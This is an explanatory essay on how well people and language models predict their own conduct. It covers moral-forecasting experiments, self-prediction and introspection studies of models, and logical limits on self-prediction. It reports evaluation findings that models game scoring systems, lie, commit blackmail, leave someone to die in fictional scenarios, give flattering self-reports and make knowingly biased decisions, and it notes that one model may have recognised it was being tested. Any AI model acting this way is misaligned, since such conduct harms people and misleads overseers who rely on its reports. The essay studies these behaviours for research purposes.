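Part of this gap comes from how the question was worded. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while the real version offered twenty decisions with many amounts to choose from. The imagined average and its spread are almost exactly what you get if two of the 26 people said they would keep everything and the other 24 said they would keep nothing. Somebody who would have paid £15 had no natural way to say so. The written version also made the right answer obvious by presenting a single choice between being generous and being cruel, rather than a slow series of small savings.

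FeldmanHall and colleagues then ran three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real experiment: a longer description, a computer task with all twenty decisions, and a near-copy in which people met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each stage, and in the last version they kept almost the same amount as in the real experiment.

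This result suggests that the forecasts were wrong because of bad inputs, not a bad theory. However, only 15 people took part in the most realistic version, and the sample shock may simply have taught them that the pain was bearable. That would still be a better input, but it would be information about the shock rather than about themselves.

People were no better at predicting others in this experiment. Of 88 people who answered a survey about it, 74% thought that participants would keep *less* when the money was real. The accuracy of people's guesses about their peers in Epley and Dunning's work may therefore depend on the conduct being familiar, such as students buying flowers.

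### Mice and volunteers

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) ran a version of the trolley problem with live mice. Each of 192 students had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from a cage of five mice to a cage holding one. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same choice, and 34% of them said they would not press the button. Only 16% of the students who faced the live mice did not press it.

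All the students had previously rated ten imaginary dilemmas, and Bostyn and colleagues checked whether those ratings predicted the choice about the mice. A stronger preference for minimising total harm roughly doubled the odds of pressing the imaginary button (odds ratio 2.14). For the real button, the ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily have produced. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical answers do not predict real behaviour.

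I̶n̶ fact the evidence for "do not predict" is thin.

The published test statistic gives the ratio of 1.35 a rough 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 found for the imaginary button. The ten dilemmas asked people what was morally appropriate rather than what they would do. The students in the room were on average 55% certain that no mouse would get a shock, although most of them felt very uncomfortable. Colman, Gold and Pulford write in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that their own experiments of this kind came earlier.

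A larger study with human victims, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, has since found a link between what people say they would do and what they do. In it, 794 people had to choose between letting two volunteers receive a painful shock and giving it to a third. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in a magazine account of the research, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

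The participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help predict their second. A track record can therefore be as poor a guide as introspection when the earlier act changes what seems fair the next time.

### Cheating less than expected

So far people have mostly overrated themselves, but in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) found that students cheated less than their peers predicted they themselves would. Students at the University of Toronto took a tedious test of 15 arithmetic problems, with $5 for anyone who got ten right. The experimenter said that a software fault would show the answer whenever they pressed the space bar, and the students believed that nobody could tell if they pressed it. They pressed it on 0.96 problems on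 average. Other students went through the same problems and said for each whether they would look. On average, they predicted that they would look on 4.82.

Teper and colleagues also recorded the students' heartbeat, breathing and sweating. Those who could really cheat were more aroused than those who only imagined it, and students with stronger reactions cheated less. The researchers infer that people sitting calmly at a screen can't call up the unease that would stop them from cheating. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't manipulate arousal, so it can't show that unease was the cause. The group comparison included only 39 people, though a larger pilot study gave the same result. In a later paper, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, Teper, Tullett and colleagues again found that forecasters predicted more cheating than took place.

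The same explanation fits the job interviews. When people fail to imagine an emotion they will feel, they overestimate their courage if the emotion is fear, and their dishonesty if it is guilt or nerves. If this is right, the lender can't correct for the error by assuming that borrowers overestimate how well they will behave. It would have to know what borrowers will feel when repayment is due.

### Intentions and obstacles

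Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in 2006 that people give too much weight to the strength of their present intentions when predicting what they will do. Suppose two students are equally determined to give blood next week, but one lives beside the clinic and the other has three exams. The first is much more likely to do it, but on this account the two will make similar forecasts, because each relies mainly on their own determination. *On the psychology of self-prediction* lists many areas where people make such optimistic forecasts, including giving blood, saving money, finishing tasks and staying in a relationship. The paper's experiments suggest that people notice the obstacles but don't lower their confidence enough to account for them, and drawing their attention to the obstacles doesn't help much.

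People know that a bystander is less likely to help when others are present. Balcetis and Dunning (2013) emphasize that people allow for this when predicting what a stranger will do, but expect that they themselves would help regardless. The same research group concludes in The Psychologist that people are "much better social psychologists than self-psychologists".

These two accounts fit together, because we can feel our own intentions but can only guess at a stranger's. We therefore have to predict a stranger's conduct mostly from the situation. Neither account explains the arithmetic test very well, though, unless the forecasters had firmly intended to cheat.

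In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Typically, 47% of people who intended to act didn't, while only 7% of those who had no intention of acting did. People's predictions that they won't do something are much more reliable than their predictions that they will, at least for things like exercise and medical check-ups, where doing nothing is easy; for the borrower, doing nothing means keeping the computers.

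A correlation also overstates the effect of the intention itself. Someone who has run every morning for years intends to run tomorrow and will, but habit explains both. Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore looked at 47 experiments that had successfully changed people's intentions. Raising intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation raised the behaviour by 0.36. Intentions do affect conduct, but if a lender talks a borrower into a firmer resolve, the borrower will improve by less than their new confidence suggests.

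### What other people know

Predictions can be wrong on average and still distinguish people who will act from those who won't. A forecaster who overestimates everyone's chances by 40 percentage points is badly biased, but may still rank people perfectly from least to most likely to act. Epley and Dunning measured these two parts of accuracy separately in a 2006 paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*. Self-predictions were more biased than predictions about other people, but better at distinguishing those who would act from those who wouldn't. People have useful private information about themselves, but are too optimistic when they use it.

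MacDonald and Ross found something similar in 1999, when they asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' romantic relationships would last. The students were the most confident and tended to be the least accurate. But their ratings of the relationship's quality predicted its survival better than anyone else's ratings did. The students had better information than their roommates but used it less well when making forecasts. A lender could therefore ask the borrower about its present wants, worries and plans, and then make the forecast itself.

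In 2010, Simine Vazire tested which traits people know best in themselves. She had 165 people rate their own personalities, had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them, and compared the ratings with their behaviour in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, which are easier to see and which people badly want to have. All three groups judged talkativeness and other outgoing traits about equally well.

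Vazire's explanation is that we judge our own traits better than other people do when a trait is hidden, but lose that advantage when the trait is flattering. Honesty is both hidden and flattering, and her study didn't test it, so it isn't clear who would judge it best. Access to my own motives might help me judge my honesty, but my wish to be honest would certainly make it harder.

A study of everyday conduct suggests that anyone trying to predict a person's behavior should ask both that person and people close to them. Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people wear a small recorder for four days and counted how often they did ordinary things such as talking, arguing or watching television. Close friends and relatives predicted these counts about as accurately as the people themselves, and each group often knew something the other didn't.

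### When self-predictions come true

Self-prediction works best when imagining the act is nearly the same as doing it. Some Swiss towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, after reading a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, origin and education. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of those towns and compared their answers with the old votes. In the real ballots, voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best-performing survey format, which showed two applicants side by side, came within about 2 points of the real effects on average, even though more than ten years had passed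 and respondents had reason to hide their prejudices.

The comparison was between the effects of each characteristic on the two sets of choices, not between individuals' forecasts and their own votes. If every respondent had been 20 points more generous in the survey than in the ballot, the effects would still have matched. Evidence about individuals comes from a pretest in *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior*, where the correlation between how people in Switzerland intended to vote in a referendum and how they voted was 0.81, far above Sheeran's average of 0.53. People predict which way they would vote much better than whether they will vote at all, and they overestimate how likely they are to vote.

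Reading a leaflet and ticking a box is much the same task in a survey as in a polling booth. It involves no fear or sacrifice and leaves little time for a change of mind. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* similarly argues, from the theory of planned behaviour (a standard psychological account of how intentions lead to action), that intentions match conduct less well when people have little control over the outcome or face a high personal risk.

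Experience seems to improve people's predictions only if they consult it. *Predictions on the go* cites research in which people underestimated their weekly spending by about 30%, even though they spend money every week. Breaking the forecast down into separate purchases made it less optimistic. Epley and Dunning's students had a good estimate of how students behave but didn't use it to predict their own behavior.

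The loan of the computers has almost everything that makes a forecast unreliable. The borrower has never given up anything so valuable, keeping the machines will take no effort, and its answer today is the one that makes it look good. It also has to predict its conduct ten years ahead, and people underestimate how much they will change. The lender could improve the forecast with a trial closer to the real event, such as asking for half the computers back after a year, when the borrower would have to stop work it cared about.

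## How well language models predict their own conduct

Making a forecast may change what the forecaster does, but researchers can avoid this problem with language models. They can ask a model what it would do, then open a new conversation in which it has no record of its answer and put it in the situation as many times as the budget allows. They can also rerun the case with one fact changed. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that such a rerun can reveal whether a particular decision was biased, which nobody can establish for a person.

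Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different conduct on different runs. A model can forecast either its answer to one prompt or a tendency, such as how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The lender has to ask about a tendency, because nobody can know today the exact prompt the borrower will face in ten years.

### Predicting one answer

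Research on this question began by asking models to predict single answers. In *Looking Inward* (first released in 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt and asked what the second character of their response would be, whether the response would be an even number, or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

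Untrained models did badly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on kinds of task that had not appeared in the training. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same examples and compared the results:

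| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap. More data would probably not have closed it. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama improved little after the first 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had only a 0.8-point advantage in predicting itself.

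The models also learned to predict how often their answers would have a given property, although their training examples recorded only the most likely answer to each prompt. Suppose that a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer will then be "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training a model on another's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The effect was weaker when Llama had to predict other properties.

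Half of the trained models' predictions were still wrong, even though the tasks were easy. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and GPT-4o did poorly even at predicting the third word of its own response. Training did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of oneself. But when further training changed the model's behaviour, its predictions partly changed to match.

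In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without giving them any special training. They asked models to predict a given word of their next response, forecast which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it, identify which of several similar questions had produced a response, and write clues from which a fresh copy of the model could guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021).

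The ethical dilemmas gave the most interesting result, because the model had to forecast the outcome of reasoning it had not yet done. Let $p$ be the distribution of a model's choices after reasoning, $p^*$ the distribution of its snap answers, and $p'$ the distribution it gives when it must forecast, again without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. Naphade and colleagues measured the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

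$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when $q$ matches $p$ and grows as they separate. For GPT-5.2, $D(p \parallel p')$ was much smaller than $D(p \parallel p^*)$, so its forecasts came closer to its considered choices than its snap answers did.

However, this may not be self-knowledge. When Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast spread the network's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this produces a more careful analysis. A more careful analysis would move the answer towards the considered choice even without self-knowledge. It would help to ask GPT-5.2 to forecast what another careful reasoner would choose, and see whether that forecast came just as close.

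### Near twins

Llama may still be the best predictor of its own behavior only because GPT-4o resembles it so little. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) accounted for resemblance between models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by testing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

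$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

For the other measure, researchers asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

Song, Mahowald and Hu found that the correlation between the preferences a model stated and those measured directly from its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as its own. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found that a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. They got the same result when models had to choose the next word of a text from Wikipedia, recent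 news, grammatical nonsense or random strings of words.

This is weaker evidence against self-prediction than it first appears. The models were asked which sentence was better English, which they could reasonably answer from general knowledge of grammar, and were never asked to predict their own output. They also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models did badly without it too. But the objection about resemblance still stands. To answer it, someone would have to train one of the models most similar to Llama on Llama's behaviour and see whether Llama kept its lead of 17 points.

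### Reporting a hidden setting

Sampling temperature is a number that whoever runs a language model sets to control how random its word choices are. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a Gemini model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. It was correct in their examples, which they counted as introspection in a "lightweight" sense.

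Song and colleagues repeated the test but varied the instruction as well as the temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. When judging sentences from the two ends of the temperature range, the models did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* attributes the reports to surface cues that anyone could use.

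The test provides little evidence about whether models can predict their own conduct. Temperature takes effect after the network has finished its computation, so a model could hardly detect it by introspection.

### Noticing an altered state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic ruled out such surface cues by changing a model's internal activity, which no outsider could read from the text. Lindsey recorded the model's activity in response to a question about a word such as "constellations", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

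With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported detecting something before the word had appeared in its output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

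In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the network's activity from just before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. It was apparently comparing the word with some trace of its earlier intention.

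Singh and colleagues doubt that models in such experiments recognise an injection as such. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the network was unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could choose between a changed prompt, a changed network and no change, they could not reliably tell the first two apart. They may have sensed only that something was odd. Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can alter those networks.

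They also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the models could have succeeded without reading their internal states.

Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, the experiments test only whether a model can detect its current state, which is introspection in the philosophers' narrow sense. A model that could detect a stray thought about bread might still be unable to predict whether it would return borrowed computers.

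### Predicting a tendency

Blandfort and Pawar tested the kind of self-knowledge that the lender needs. Their nine evaluations measured, among other things, how often models discriminate between applicants, give in to pressure, game a scoring system, lie, break an airline's rules for its agents, or commit blackmail in a fictional office. They tested nine models from six companies and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

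Each evaluation covers a range of conditions, such as academic subjects in the test of giving in to pressure. In that test, the model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons when a user insists on another option. The model predicts its rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model whose predictions rise and fall with the measured rates gets a high score even if they are all too low. Predicting 0% for every subject gets a score of zero.

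| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| *From a description of the situation* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| *From the model's record in other conditions* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| *From the exact test questions* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
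| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| *Without asking any model* | |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so predictions seem no worse when the question isn't about the model itself. The 0.35 somewhat overstates how well the other models predict, because averaging several answers removes noise that remains in a single one. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar took each model's answers about itself separately. These answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

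Reaching the highest figure, 0.53, requires a record of how other models behaved in the same conditions. A lender with a similar record of other borrowers should use it before asking the borrower anything, but there would be no such record for a loan unlike any before it.

One might suspect that the models had nothing distinctive to know, because they all behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour was peculiar to that model. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between its rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the peculiar share is

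$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

For accuracy on exam questions this came to about 0.04, since models find the same subjects hard, and a failure of self-knowledge there means little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 0.97. The models had a great deal to know about themselves in that test, yet their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11, even when they had seen the exact opening of each case. (They did have to predict the course of a long exchange with a customer from its opening, which would be difficult for anyone.)

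After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' measured behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behaviour (partial correlation 0.12). This could be self-knowledge, but a model that was good at reading the questions would show the same correlation.

Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain the poor results either. Survey researchers sometimes ask people only *how many* items on a list apply to them, so that nobody has to admit to a particular one. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with their six smaller models on four evaluations, and the correlation between the answers and the models' behaviour was 0.00.

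### Answers that flatter

Asking models about "you" did change the rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 percentage points. On exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on a model, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

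The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. When asked what it would do, a model often states a policy ("I would not") and puts the rate at exactly zero, but the same model estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar compared answers to individual test questions and found that in 27% of cases the model gave zero for itself and a higher figure for agents in general, while the reverse happened in 3%.

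A more flattering answer can be more accurate. In the test of gaming a scoring system, models working from a description underestimated their own rate by 0.02 on average, while their figure for agents in general was too high by 0.31. A lender who marked down every self-report by 15 points would therefore make some of them less accurate.

The models therefore had the flattering bias that Epley and Dunning found in people, but lacked the private information that made people's self-predictions useful despite that bias.

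Larger models did not clearly do better. Blandfort and Pawar compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with six smaller models on four of the evaluations. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the larger models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible. Where the larger models did predict themselves better, they were also better, by about as much, at predicting AI agents in general. Some of them behaved well too consistently for their predictions to be tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, never took the harmful action in the blackmail and similar scenarios, so there was no variation to predict. The experiment can't rule out that GPT-5.5 recognised it was being tested.

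### Why one skill doesn't bring the other

Binder and colleagues found that a trained model can predict its own answers better than an outsider can, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models can't predict their own tendencies better than an outsider can. Both can be true. To check, Blandfort and Pawar gave four models the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, and then tested both abilities:

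| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

One hypothesis is that a model begins to compute its answer as it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect questions about that answer to information already present. But no single run of the network computes how often the model gives in across a thousand conversations. That rate follows from the weights, much as the number of biscuits a person eats in a month follows from their appetite and habits, but it isn't stored anywhere for the model to read. Training on measured rates taught a model particular figures for some narrow topics, but it also changed the behaviour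 that the figures described.

A simpler possible explanation is that skills models learn through narrow training often fail to carry over to other tasks. Predicting the second letter of an answer is very different from predicting whether one will lie under pressure. Having a model write out its answer to each test question before predicting its rate could distinguish between the explanations. If its predictions then improved, it had been able to simulate itself all along but had not done so. This may work for models because people's forecasts of their weekly spending become less optimistic when they consider each purchase separately.

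Under either explanation, the lender should ask the borrower about specific cases, in as much detail as possible, and add up the answers itself.

### Explanations that help an outsider

Models can also say something useful about their conduct by explaining a decision they have just made. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model then predicts its verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

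$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For example, if the predictor was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain would be 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some private information about their own reasons.

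Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

These explanations come after a real decision, and the test cases are very similar to the original one. Both conditions make the task easier than the borrower's, but a lender could create them by making a small loan, asking the borrower why it repaid, and using the explanation to predict whether it would repay a slightly larger loan.

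The evidence about stated preferences is more mixed. Blandfort and Pawar list several studies, including one by Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, in which models' stated preferences or values predicted their behaviour in particular settings. They also list several that found persistent gaps between the two. They object that neither group of studies checked how well one could predict the same behaviour without asking the model. For example, a model that says it prefers honesty and then tells the truth may only be saying and doing what most models would.

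### Running a copy instead of imagining

Unlike a person, a model can give an imagined situation to a copy of itself and see what the copy does. Matan Mazor and Brian Christian tested this option by giving Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with the applicant's race and sex either stated or left out. The version that left them out showed what each model would have decided without that information.

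Stating race and sex shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 47. Christian and Mazor then told the model to answer as it would have if it hadn't known these facts. This reduced the differences between groups somewhat, but its answers moved further from those it gave when it really didn't know, and the average gap grew from 3.85 to 9.24. Qwen's gap grew from 1.34 to 5.46. On average, then, both models' ordinary answers were closer to their uninformed answers than their attempts to imagine not knowing were.

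When Christian and Mazor gave both models the verdict of a copy that had not seen the applicant's race or sex, the models mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the uninformed ones than they had without any instruction, and no group still had a significant advantage. When GPT-4.1 instead had the same instruction and a tool for calling a copy, it used the tool in only 35% of cases, and it sometimes left in a "he" or "she" that revealed the applicant's sex.

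The models did not always act on an accurate prediction when they had one. In a second experiment, they judged disputes between the user and someone else, and could see the verdict of a copy that did not know which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases where the verdict favoured the user, but in only 76% where it went against them. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly biased.

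Running a copy removes the errors that come from imagining a decision instead of making it. In the earlier notation, the copy gives $D(s')$ exactly, but the prediction can still be wrong if the described situation, $s'$, differs from the real one, $s$. Christian and Mazor could avoid this because they had the full text of each case and only needed to delete a few words.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict how a model would behave in an evaluation by having another model write similar scenarios and running the tested model on them. The average correlation between its behaviour in these scenarios and in the real evaluation was only 0.14. Seeing the original test questions did not help the scenario writer overall, and in the tests of blackmail and similar acts it lowered the correlation from 0.56 to 0.27. The writer had copied the format of the originals, including the inbox full of emails,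 but had mostly failed to recreate the pressure that led to the harmful choice. In one original scenario, some models left someone to die in up to 85% of runs, but models behaved well in nearly every imitation of it.

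## Predicting a choice you have not yet made

When a copy of a model decides a case in a separate conversation, its verdict has no effect on the original unless somebody passes it on. But the borrower will remember saying "I would", and the memory may affect what it does. Logic limits what an agent in that position can predict, though less than some philosophers have claimed.

### The agent that does the opposite

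Suppose a program prints a prediction of whether it will press a red button or a green one, and then presses the other. The program is simple and deterministic, but it can never print a correct prediction, however intelligent it is and however well it can analyze its own code. Nobody else can give it a correct prediction either, if it responds by pressing the other button.

Let $f(p)$ be what an agent does after receiving the prediction $p$. The prediction is correct only if $f(p) = p$. With two options, an agent can respond in only four ways:

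| Agent | Told "red" | Told "green" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | presses green | presses red | none |
| Compliant | presses red | presses green | both |
| Set on red | presses red | presses red | "red" |
| Set on green | presses green | presses green | "green" |

Forecasting a probability sometimes helps. If an agent responds to the forecast "red with probability $q$" by pressing red with probability $1 - q$, then a forecast of 50% is correct. But if it presses green whenever the forecast for red is 50% or more, and red otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

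The neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought this kind of reasoning explained why we feel free. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows everything about your brain and wants to tell you whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. Reading the prediction changes the brain it was based on. The observer can allow for that change, but the corrected prediction would change your brain in a different way, and so on without end. For the person who receives it, the prediction is "merely an invitation to choose how to act". MacKay credits the basic point to the philosopher Karl Popper, who published it in 1950.

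MacKay goes too far in concluding that nobody can correctly predict your voluntary acts to you. If you would eat porridge whatever anyone said, the observer's corrected prediction is the same as the first one, and the regress stops. MacKay could reply that you still have the power to prove the observer wrong. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he contrasts such forecasts with astronomy, where anyone who accepts the theory and the data is logically committed to the predicted date of an eclipse. That may be a good point about freedom, but the lender can rely on an accurate forecast even if the borrower has the power to defy it.

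MacKay also accepts that an observer who keeps quiet might be right every time. Even the contrary program is easy to predict from outside, since anyone who sees it print "red" knows it will press green. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that we can't always predict a free agent, even if we have full information about the agent and its situation and the agent never decides at random. The contrary program is an example, provided it can read the prediction or work it out itself. A lender who seals a written forecast in an envelope avoids the problem.

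### The cost of simulating yourself

A different problem arises if an agent predicts itself by exact simulation as part of making the decision. When the borrower simulates itself deciding, the simulated borrower must do the same, and the process never finishes. Suppose the whole decision takes $t$ steps. The exact simulation takes at least $t$ steps and everything else takes $c > 0$ more, so $t \geq t + c$, which is impossible for any finite $t$. Memory is also a problem because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the agent that contains it.

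The simulation can finish if the simulated agent doesn't simulate itself in turn. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes such an agent for computer games, a guard that should act as if it can't see a player who has drunk a magic potion, unless the player becomes a serious threat. The program removes the player from the scene, runs the guard's decision-making on what remains, and gives the guard the result. The simulated guard sees no such player, so it doesn't need to run another simulation.

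People's self-simulations presumably finish for the same reason. The borrower imagines handing over the computers without imagining itself wondering what it will do. This makes the simulation inexact, because it leaves out the forecast that the real borrower will have made.

Even a simulation that finishes saves the borrower no time if it goes through all the reasoning that will produce the choice. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) adapts a proof by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no cleverer method could always be quicker than making the decision.

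Lloyd gives every decision-making program a number and a time limit, and counts silence as "no". Suppose a method $f$ could work out, within the same time limit, how any program $d$ would answer any yes-or-no question $k$. We could then write a contrary program $g$. Given the number $k$, it uses $f$ to find out how program $k$ answers question $k$, and gives the opposite answer:

$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k, k).$$

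Since $g$ also runs within the time limit, it has its own number. When we give $g$ that number, $f$ must return whatever $g$ outputs, but $g$ outputs the opposite of what $f$ returns. This is a contradiction, so no such $f$ exists. Any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. A similar argument, based on Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, shows that if there is no time limit, no method can always tell whether a program will reach a decision.

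Lloyd's "Turing test" is a set of four questions to ask yourself. Do you make decisions? Do you make them by reasoning that a computer could carry out? Can you at least partly simulate your own behaviour and other people's? Can you predict your own decisions? Lloyd expects anyone who honestly answers yes to the first three to answer no to the fourth, and to believe they have free will. The test is about why an agent would believe this, and its result is the same whether or not the world is deterministic.

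The proof shows that a method covering *every* possible program must fail or run slowly on some of them. It doesn't prove Lloyd's further claim that anyone predicting our decisions must work at least as hard, on average, as we do in making them. Many decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd describes how, at a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, without reproducing his deliberation, because she remembered the previous lunches.

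Lloyd accepts that better methods can keep reducing the error rate, although no general method can reach zero. So these proofs still allow a borrower to be right about itself 95% of the time, or a lender to predict the borrower with less computation than the borrower would need to predict itself.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Knowing your own choice in advance can also lead you to choose badly. *Embedded Agency* explains how with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and that it will receive whichever bill it takes. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

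This may be less safe than it looks because of the statement $P$: "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0."

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of $P$. It will then take the five, because $5 is more than $0.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In formal logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of $P$ is true too.
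4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove this.
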